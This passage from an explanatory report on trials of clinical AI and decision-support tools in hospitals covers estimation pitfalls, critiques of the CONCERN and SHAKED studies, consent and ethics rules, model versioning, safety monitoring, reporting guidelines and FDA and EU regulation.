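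The four-point estimate applies only to the 40% of patients in the example for whom staff would use the tool only if assigned to it. Staff would use the tool for another 20% of patients in either arm and would never use it for the remaining 40%, so assignment makes no difference to those patients. The whole 1.6-point difference therefore comes from the first group, whose average benefit is four points (1.6 ÷ 0.4). The tool might help the other patients more or less than that.

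The division is valid only under several assumptions:

- Chance decided the arms, so these groups are about the same size in each.
- Assignment affects patients only through use of the tool. This fails if training that came with the tool improved care even among staff who never opened it.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned, such as a doctor who consults a chatbot only because the hospital withheld its own.
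- One patient's assignment doesn't affect another patient's care.
- "Use" means the same thing in both arms. A private chatbot that can't see the patient's record is not the same tool.

Even small violations can distort the estimate. If training alone added one point in the tool arm, the observed difference would be 2.6 points, and dividing by 0.4 would give 6.5 instead of four. In intensive care, it is also hard to rule out that doctors apply what they learn from one patient's alerts to another patient. If a doctor does this for a comparison patient without opening the tool, the log has no record of use even though the tool has changed that patient's care.

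The division also magnifies uncertainty. If the 95% interval around 1.6 ran from −0.2 to 3.4, the interval around four would run from −0.5 to 8.5. If the effect of assignment isn't significant, this method can't produce a significant effect of use.

### Why not compare users with non-users?

Comparing patients whose doctors used the tool with those whose doctors did not is unreliable because doctors choose which patients to use it for.

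In a 2022 study of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours died less often than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, objected that doctors respond quickly when they already suspect sepsis, so the lower death rate may be due to care that was already under way rather than to the alert.

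To demonstrate the problem, the researchers invented an alert that could not work. They took the records of emergency patients with sepsis in two health systems and chose at random when each patient's "alert" fired. Of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that moment, they put 60% in the "study arm". Doctors often order this blood test when they suspect sepsis. Everyone else, including patients with no lactate result, went into the "control arm".

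| | Study arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| First health system: deaths in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| First health system: median time to antibiotics | 2.2 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Second health system: deaths in hospital | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Second health system: median time to antibiotics | 1.7 hours | 3.3 hours |

The imaginary alert seemed to save lives in both systems. This apparent benefit remained after Nemati and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, organ failure and lactate level, and disappeared only when they adjusted for whether a patient had a lactate result at all. The paper shows that this kind of comparison can make a useless alert look effective, but not that TREWS is useless. Two of the team co-founded a company, Healcisio.

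The bias can also make a tool look harmful. In the observational study *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool*, alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm appeared to increase deaths. The researchers suspected that differences between the patients, rather than the alerts, explained the result.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

Clinicians can also start using a tool less during a trial. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in an emergency department. Yesil (2026) summarises the main results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. The study followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool. Use fell from 68% to 30%, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs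 clinically appropriate.

The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (95% interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil blames tiredness for the fall in use. That may be part of it, but a doctor late in a shift may also have more patients to look after. Tiredness within a shift can't easily explain a fall over four weeks, because doctors start each new shift rested. The novelty may have worn off. Doctors used the tool more for radiology consultations, so some were probably choosing the cases where it seemed most useful.

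Average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Low use may have diluted a real benefit, but with only one unit on each side, the researchers could not have separated the tool's effect from other differences between the units. According to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, the developers of Shaked, apparently the same system, say it cut the time to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The four-week study does not support effects that large.

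The same problem could arise in an intensive care trial. If a tool improves decisions by four points when staff use it, and nobody in the comparison arm has it, the average benefit is 2.7 points at 68% use and 1.2 points at 30% use. A trial lasting only a few weeks could therefore overstate what a hospital would gain over a year. Patients who deteriorate near the end of a shift would also get less help from the tool than the average suggests.

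### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN, the warning system described earlier, looks for patterns in nurses' record-keeping. For example, a nurse who is worried about a patient may check vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires a check every six. Each hour, the software uses these patterns to show a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that staff see when they log in. They can click the icon to see the reasons, but it doesn't interrupt them.

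The trial tested the system on 74 units, 37 in each arm, in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. It ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, a preprint by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), describes the trial, as does *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025), published later in *Nature Medicine*. The counts below come from the preprint.

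| First event in a hospital stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

A hazard ratio compares the rates of an event in the two arms over time. Here the rate of death was 35.6% lower with CONCERN, and the rate of unanticipated transfers to intensive care was 24.9% higher. NEJM Journal Watch gives the same death rates for the journal version and calculates that the system prevented one death for every 250 patients.

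Patients with CONCERN also left hospital more than half a day sooner on average, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a summary for JournalFeed, Liu puts the reduction in length of stay at 11.2% but also gives a ratio of 0.91, which would mean about 9%.

#### Patients who changed arms

*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes a plan to compare units over time. The team dropped this analysis because so many patients moved between units, and followed individual patients instead.

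For deaths and other events, the team divided each stay into 12-hour periods, the length of a typical shift, and let a patient's trial arm change when the patient moved between units. It assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that shift. For length of stay, it assigned the whole stay to the arm where the patient had spent the most time.

This method assigns each event to the unit where it happened, but only the units were randomised. Staff decided where patients went next, and the score may have influenced those decisions. Suppose a patient's icon turns red on Monday on a ward with CONCERN. On Tuesday the patient has a planned move to an intensive care unit in the usual-care arm, and on Wednesday the patient dies. The death counts against usual care, although the warning came on a ward with the tool. The team says that CONCERN predicts deterioration up to 42 hours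 (more than three shifts) earlier than other systems, so this could happen fairly often.

Transfers could also have hidden part of a benefit. A patient who started treatment early because of a red icon might have moved to a usual-care unit and survived there. Doctors who covered units in both arms may have applied what they learned from the score to usual-care patients too.

#### Nine intensive care units against twelve

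The team randomised units separately within each health system but did not balance the arms by type of unit. The CONCERN arm had 28 wards and 9 intensive care units, and the usual-care arm had 25 wards and 12 intensive care units.

The CONCERN arm had 53% of the wards and 54% of the stays. The extra wards may explain most of the difference in stays, since wards usually admit more patients than intensive care units. Differences in unit size or in how many patients met the entry rules could also have contributed.

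The extra intensive care units matter more, because the sickest patients go there. The hazard ratio for death is adjusted for time in intensive care, so the imbalance should not explain the whole result. Deaths were 42% less common with CONCERN before adjustment and 36% less common afterwards. The adjustment works only if intensive care patients in the two arms were about equally ill, and the evidence for that is limited. The preprint relies on a score for long-term illnesses and on where patients went when they left hospital, which the tool could have affected. Neither measures how ill patients were when they reached the unit.

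The main length-of-stay model did not adjust for intensive care. Very ill patients who spent weeks in intensive care were more likely to count towards the usual-care arm because it had more intensive care units. This imbalance may explain some of the apparent half-day reduction in length of stay.

#### Deaths the analysis did not count

A death counted only if it was the patient's first event. If a patient had an unanticipated transfer to intensive care and died there a week later, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death. Since CONCERN increased these transfers, it could have removed some deaths from the count without preventing them.

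The extra transfers can't account for the whole difference in deaths. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN arm would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 181 and 505, which is 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers than expected. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, they would explain less than half of the gap. But the count also leaves out anyone who died after developing sepsis, which was the first event in about 3,000 stays. Total deaths in each arm would better show whether the system saves lives.

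The team also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any trial event. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient. If that happened often, the CONCERN arm would have lost some of the patients most likely to die. Comparing the number of these exclusions in the two arms would help show whether the icon had this effect.

Keeping each patient in the arm of the first study unit they entered, and counting every death, would prevent later transfers from biasing the estimate. The estimate would be diluted, but a reduction in deaths that still appeared in this analysis would be much more convincing.

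#### How others have read the result

Published comment on the trial has been mostly admiring, and there seems to have been no formal critique. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, calls the findings "enormous" but also asks whether all the patients rescued early would have needed it. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that earlier transfers gave staff time to treat patients before they got worse. Liu advises hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting a system like this one.

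Warnings do not always lead to more transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, alerts about 571 patients were either sent to a rapid response team or hidden. In the alert arm, 17.8% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the arm where alerts were hidden.

A later study, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, gives some support to the idea behind CONCERN. It tried to predict cardiac arrest and death 12 hours ahead, and scored models by their F-measure, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of events caught and has a maximum of 1. A model that used nurses' record-keeping scored 0.19, one that used clinical data 0.16, and one that used both 0.25. Nurses' records seem to add information, but these scores are low, and a 36%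 fall in deaths is a lot to expect from such predictions. This is only a mild reason for doubt, because the trial used a different model.

### Patients the tool reaches less often

Even if a tool works equally well for every patient it assesses, it may assess some groups less often. Suppose a sepsis model needs a lactate result, and showing clinicians its score raises the chance of correct treatment by 4 percentage points. If staff test 80% of patients in one group and 50% in another, the average benefit is 3.2 points in the first group and 2 in the second.

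Researchers who analysed only patients with a score would report four points for both groups and miss the gap. They could also bias the comparison between arms, because staff with the tool may order more lactate tests, which would change who gets a score. It is safer to include every eligible patient and report how many in each group had a score.

CONCERN depends on nurses' records in a similar way. Gleason points out that record-keeping varies between units and between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses may enter vital signs later when a shift is busy. The score could then rise late for the patients who most need to be noticed. Language might matter too, since nurses may write fewer notes about a patient who can't describe a new pain to them. There is little direct evidence on this. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a patient whose accent an on-screen AI nurse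 can't understand, but the scene is fiction based on nurses' experiences and doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Access to the tool is also unequal between hospitals. A trial can include only sites that can connect the software to their records, and the CONCERN team warns that results from urban hospitals in one part of the United States may not apply elsewhere. That warning deserves attention because the kidney alert trial described earlier found excess deaths only in non-teaching hospitals.

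Clinicians may also respond differently to the same advice depending on who the patient is. Goh, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 50 American physicians in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025). Each physician was randomly assigned to watch a video of either a white male actor or a Black female actor describing chest pain from the same script. Physicians answered four questions about the case and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4.

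| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man (25 physicians) | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman (25 physicians) | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about 18 points, with no significant difference in improvement (p = 0.88). The study gives no sign that the advice introduced or worsened a bias, but the advice also did not narrow the initial gap of 16 points. That gap favoured the Black woman, contrary to an earlier study that used the same videos.

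The result is weak evidence of equal benefit. With 25 physicians per group and a single case, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Race and sex changed together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. For two of the four questions, every physician saw the same prepared reply, so the experiment mostly tested how physicians treat identical advice. On a ward, the advice may differ between patients, or one patient may get none.

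### Remedies and their costs

Assigning whole units to an arm is the usual protection against contamination, but *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends randomising individuals wherever possible, partly because cluster trials have a greater risk of bias. Cluster trials also need more patients, about six times as many in the earlier example with 500 patients per unit. If one in eight comparison patients gets the benefit of the tool, and staff use it for everyone in the tool arm, an individually randomised trial needs only about 31% more patients. It would need six times as many only if contamination reached almost 60%.

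*Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, a protocol for a trial on preventing infections after surgery, makes the same argument about sample size. It proposes randomising each hospital day by day, so that a whole team gives the same care until the next morning. This suits an operation that finishes in a day much better than an intensive care stay. Sample size is also not the only concern, because the individually randomised trial in the example would still underestimate the benefit by an eighth. The mental health review is mildly reassuring on that point, as it found little difference in effect size between individual and cluster assignment within trials that used both.

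A washout period is a gap after a switch during which researchers don't count outcomes. In a crossover trial with four-week blocks, a one-week washout discards a quarter of the data, so the trial has to run a third longer. The washout excludes many of the patients who experienced both conditions, but doctors keep what they have learned. In a trial like CONCERN, researchers could ignore the first day after a patient changes arms. They would lose events from a period when many patients are at their sickest. The tool might also have influenced which patients moved.

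Balanced allocation needs far fewer resources. One of CONCERN's health systems had 12 intensive care units in the trial and the other had nine. If the team had randomised intensive care units separately from wards within each system, the first would have split six and six and the second five and four, so the arms would have differed by one intensive care unit instead of three. However, each extra characteristic used to balance the arms leaves fewer units in each group to randomise. A team could also put units that share doctors in the same arm, which reduces contamination but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

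Exposure logs record when the tool displayed its output and who opened it. They take little extra work if the record system already collects the data, and without them researchers can't tell an ineffective tool from an unused one. Syfrah's copy of the CONCERN registry entry lists clinicians' use of the system as one of the study's questions, but the preprint reports only patient outcomes. Logs would have been of limited help in that study, because the icon was on a list that staff saw whenever they logged in, and a log can't show whether anyone noticed the icon's colour.

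Hospital logs won't record a doctor's use of a chatbot on their own phone. Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask a random sample of clinicians in both arms whether they used one during the shift they had just finished. This takes staff time and may prompt some doctors to try a chatbot, so it is best to keep the survey short and run it equally often in each arm.

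## What must be settled before the trial starts?

Before randomising anyone, a team needs a ruling on whether its project counts as research, because that largely determines whether it has to ask patients for consent. The team also has to specify exactly which tool it is testing and who can switch the tool off.

### Research or quality improvement?

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics board and the participants' informed consent. Quality improvement, in which a hospital changes its own care and checks the result, usually needs neither. A randomised test of an alert can fit either description.

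Before starting the A/B tests described earlier, NYU Langone asked its ethics board whether they counted as research. The board classed them as quality improvement, according to Horwitz and colleagues, because staff involved in patients' care ran the projects to improve their own hospital, promoted practices that were already recommended, and would promptly adopt changes that worked. The board also considered the risk minimal and the lessons probably specific to NYU. On this view, randomisation alone does not make a project research.

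The claim that the lessons are local is the weakest of these grounds, because the team registers its protocols publicly and plans to publish most of its results. US officials say that planning to publish does not by itself make a project research, but a team that wants to show that a sepsis model would work in other hospitals can hardly call its findings local.

NYU's criteria would probably apply to other tests like this:

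| Test | Likely ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of an alert for recommended care | Quality improvement | Little risk, and both versions promote accepted practice |
| A new sepsis alert, displayed or silent | Uncertain, often research | Nobody knows whether it helps, and other hospitals would want the answer |
| A model that recommends vasopressor doses | Research | The trial tests whether the advice is safe |
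| Written cases with planted errors | Research | The aim is general knowledge about how clinicians decide |

The ethics board should make this decision, because the team has an interest in the lighter rules.

### Can a trial go ahead without consent?

Many intensive care patients are too sedated or confused to consent to a trial, and a sepsis alert can't wait until someone reaches a relative. If researchers randomise a whole unit, a patient can't fully opt out, because staff apply what they learn from the alerts to everyone.

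US rules let an ethics board waive consent if the research involves minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare. Researchers must also show that they need any identifiable data they use, and should inform participants afterwards where appropriate. The relevant risk is the one the trial adds. For a patient in septic shock, who is already in great danger, a choice between two wordings of an alert adds almost no risk, but a wrong vasopressor dose could add a lot.

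The US Food and Drug Administration's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), classes sepsis alarms as medical devices. A trial of whether one is safe and effective can therefore come under federal rules for device studies, even if the project is called quality improvement. Since 2024, those rules have also allowed consent waivers for minimal-risk research.

Supporters of these trials argue that comparing two accepted practices is no riskier than choosing one of them untested. A hospital can switch on an alert for all patients without asking them. If it switches the alert on for only half of them, no patient faces a risk that the hospital couldn't already have imposed, and the hospital finds out which option is better. The argument is most convincing when a service can't reach everyone. NYU's community health workers were enrolling only 7% of eligible patients, so choosing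 patients at random deprived no more people of the service than before.

The main objection is that people become subjects of an experiment without knowing it. NYU does not let patients or clinicians opt out. Horwitz and colleagues defend this by arguing that an opt-out would be impractical and is not ethically required for quality improvement. But a person can reasonably object to being studied without their knowledge, even if no harm results. Two accepted practices may also suit different patients, and random assignment can override a doctor's judgement about which is better for a particular patient.

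A tool that looks harmless may still harm patients. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the kidney alert trial described earlier, more patients died when the alert was visible. If that excess was real, the trial exposed patients to a danger they had not agreed to. However, a hospital that installed the alert without a trial would have exposed about twice as many patients and had no comparison arm to reveal the problem.

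The case for waiving consent is strong when a trial compares two wordings of an alert, but weak when it tests a model that chooses treatments. In either case, the hospital can tell people about the trial by putting up notices, speaking to families on admission and publishing a list of current tests. It can also let patients withhold their records from the analysis, although this could bias the result if more patients refuse in one arm than in the other.

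### Clinicians are study subjects too

A live trial may record how quickly each nurse responds to an alert and how often each doctor overrides the tool. A manager might want those figures for an appraisal, and a lawyer might want to know who dismissed a correct warning. In SCREEN, the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, ward managers could see how quickly staff acknowledged the alerts.

Fear of such uses can also distort the results. A doctor who expects criticism for overriding the tool may accept advice they would otherwise reject, and researchers could mistake this for automation bias.

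The protocol should say who can see data on individual clinicians and rule out its use in appraisals or discipline. Staff must be told of any exception, such as evidence that a clinician is putting patients in danger, before they take part. Replacing names with codes gives little protection on a small unit where only two consultants work nights, so researchers may have to report results for larger groups. Junior doctors may find it hard to refuse their head of department, so someone else should invite them to take part in surveys or vignettes.

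### Fixing the tool

A drug trial specifies the drug and the dose. These are the equivalents for decision support:

| What to fix | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | One product name can cover several successive models |
| Prompt and settings | A small change in the instructions can change a language model's advice |
| Alert threshold | It determines how many true and false alerts staff receive |
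| Interface | Staff may respond differently to a pop-up and to an icon on a list |
| Training | Staff who know the tool's weaknesses may check its advice more carefully |
| Rule for updates | Someone has to decide which changes can wait until the trial ends |

If a supplier runs the language model on its own computers, researchers should ask for a dated version that will remain available until the last patient has finished the trial, and log the version with every reply. They can also submit the same invented cases every week to check whether the model has changed. They need several replies to each case, because the answers vary even when the model stays the same.

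Keeping the threshold fixed is not enough if the model changes. Suppose a new version gives stable patients slightly higher risk scores, so that specificity falls from 90% to 85%. On the 20-bed unit described earlier, false alerts at the same threshold would rise from 198 to 297 per 100 shifts.

### When the model changes midway

If the supplier updates the tool during a trial without announcing it, the result can be an average that is true of neither version. Suppose the first version raises the share of correct decisions by six percentage points, and halfway through the supplier replaces it with a second version that lowers the share by two. With equal numbers of patients before and after the update, the trial would show an average gain of two points. A hospital that bought the tool on that evidence would get the second version, which makes decisions worse.

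Late model updates are especially problematic in stepped-wedge trials. In the three-unit example earlier, every unit has the alert switched on by month seven. If the supplier updated the model then, no unit would still have the alert off for comparison, so investigators could not separate the new version's effect from other changes over time.

A team can plan for an update by keeping a comparison arm throughout and estimating a separate effect for each version:

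outcome = unit's level + period's level + effect 1 × (1 if version 1 is active) + effect 2 × (1 if version 2 is active)

If the tool is updated during the trial, researchers can estimate the effect of each version by comparing units that have it with units that lack the tool over the same months. The difference between the two effects is still not a fair test of the versions, because staff have had more practice by the time the second one arrives. A fair test would require randomising between the old and new versions after the update. Comparing the versions also takes many more patients than detecting an overall effect, as any comparison of subgroups does.

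Running the new version silently before introducing it shows how many patients would get different advice. If that is one in a hundred, and the changes are minor, analysing both versions together is reasonable. Security flaws and dangerous errors must be fixed without waiting for these checks, so the protocol should name who can approve an urgent fix. Researchers should record when the fix was made and report the results before and after it separately.

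### Who can stop the trial?

In a trial that could affect survival, an independent monitoring board should review the results by arm while the investigators remain unaware of them. The board needs expertise in intensive care and statistics, and at least one member who understands the software. No member should have a financial tie to the software's maker.

The earliest warning signs are technical, such as missing data or a sudden change in the share of patients the tool flags. The kidney ultrasound model described earlier classed every kidney as obstructed in silent mode, which a daily count would have revealed almost at once. Clinical signs take longer to appear and include deaths, cardiac arrests, doses outside a safe range, and delayed treatment of patients for whom no alert fired.

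Stopping a trial for harm should usually require less evidence than stopping it for benefit. Suppose a board reviews the results after 1,000 patients per arm, of whom about 20% would normally have died. It might pause the trial if the tool arm had about 30 more deaths than the other arm, an excess that chance alone would produce about 5% of the time. To stop early for benefit, it might require about 60 fewer deaths in the tool arm, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

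Even this relatively cautious rule would miss most realistic harms. If the tool raised mortality from 20% to 22%, the rule would trigger a pause only about 30% of the time. A board therefore can't rely on deaths alone, and reviewers should also examine individual cases where staff followed bad advice.

The senior clinician on duty needs to be able to switch the tool off at any hour without asking the investigators or the supplier. Staff also need a fallback, particularly if the tool has replaced an older warning score. They should rehearse switching the tool off and using the fallback before the first patient enters the trial. Researchers should report how long the tool was off during the trial.

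### What researchers have to report

Three guidelines cover different stages of testing:

| Guideline | Stage | What it asks for, in addition to ordinary trial details |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Protocol, before the trial | Intended use, version, input data, how staff will use the output, and plans for analysing errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small studies with live patients | How people used the tool, its usability, safety problems, and any changes made during the study |
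| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Report of a completed randomised trial | The version tested, handling of poor or missing data, the output's role in decisions, and an analysis of errors |

SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the general checklist for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 to the one for trial reports. Both general checklists were updated in April 2025, with more on data sharing and the involvement of patients and the public. The AI items were written for the older versions, so a trial team has to match them to the new ones itself.

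Munoz and colleagues reviewed ten intensive care trials, found few benefits to patients, and assessed the trials against the CONSORT-AI criteria. Reports often gave incomplete information on basic points, including where a model's data came from, which version ran, and how clinicians interacted with it. Without the version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial.

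A trial can be reported completely even if the tool gives poor advice. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education*, a review of AI-written teaching cases, similarly notes that guidelines such as these mainly standardise how researchers describe a study and do not set criteria for judging the material itself.

### The IMPACT framework

*The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for judging AI output. A group in Taiwan drafted them from existing tools for assessing health information, then revised them after a symposium and an international review. In December 2025, 42 panellists voted on six broad domains and 24 more specific items.

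To keep an item, at least 70% of voters had to call it necessary and at least 80% had to call it relevant. The panel kept all six domains and 21 items:

| Domain | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Integration | Sets clear goals and fits the evidence to this patient |
| Mastery | Reasons correctly, admits uncertainty and respects ethical standards |
| Precision | Gives accurate, current and specific information without bias |
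| Applicability | Recommends steps that staff can carry out on this unit |
| Comprehensiveness | Covers the whole case, including harms and the patient's wishes |
| Timeliness | Puts urgent actions first and says when to reassess |

Accuracy was the only item that every voter called necessary. The three rejected items were explaining mechanisms, offering alternatives and planning next steps, the last of which missed the threshold by one vote. The steering committee judged that all three overlapped with other items. Leaving out alternatives is debatable because experts in this field often disagree, though lists of options did not improve decisions in Sivaraman's sepsis experiment.

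The vote shows that these specialists value the criteria, but not that high-scoring advice improves care. Yeh and colleagues have not yet linked scores to patients' outcomes. The wider panel's 58 members came from 12 countries and regions, but 36 were from Taiwan and only three were intensive care nurses. No patients took part. In a separate test, eight clinicians scored AI-written reports on past cases and agreed with each other fairly well.

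The framework rates individual answers, so it can't replace the trial guidelines or show whether clinicians will catch a bad answer. It could still help investigators choose between models before a trial, and check during the trial whether an update has made the answers worse on a fixed set of cases.

### What American and European rules require

Under the FDA guidance issued on 29 January 2026, decision support software must meet four conditions to avoid regulation as a medical device. It can't analyse medical images or continuous signals, it must use ordinary medical information, and it must support a clinician's judgement without directing it. The clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation.

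Most intensive care alerts do not meet the last condition, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent. It also cites automation bias. Software that warns of deterioration from hourly oxygen and heart rate readings is therefore a device. Warnings about drug interactions can be exempt, as can software that suggests several intravenous fluids from a patient's daily blood tests.

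The FDA also says it will not enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is unlikely to help the maker of a vasopressor model, since vasopressor decisions are urgent and several plans may be reasonable. For less urgent decisions, it remains unclear which software the policy covers. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January revision, notes that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

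In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems to existing medical device law. One is to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. AI medical devices are generally high-risk, except for a narrow group that makers can certify themselves, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

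*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Models already on the market by then need not meet them unless their design changes significantly. An update could therefore bring a tool under the new rules as well as complicate a trial.

The amendment also lets makers of AI medical devices test them in real conditions before putting them on sale. The Act requires informed consent for such tests and limits them to six months, which can be extended once by up to another six. SCREEN, by comparison, lasted 21 months. The separate rules on clinical studies of medical devices still apply.

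These requirements may change again. The Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), describes a proposal to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Several governments support the proposal, but the European Parliament does not expect to vote on its position until early 2027.

Both systems regulate products with a stated purpose, so they suit a sepsis alarm better than a chatbot that can discuss any patient. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (2026) argues that regulators will need new forms of oversight as research moves towards general-purpose AI.
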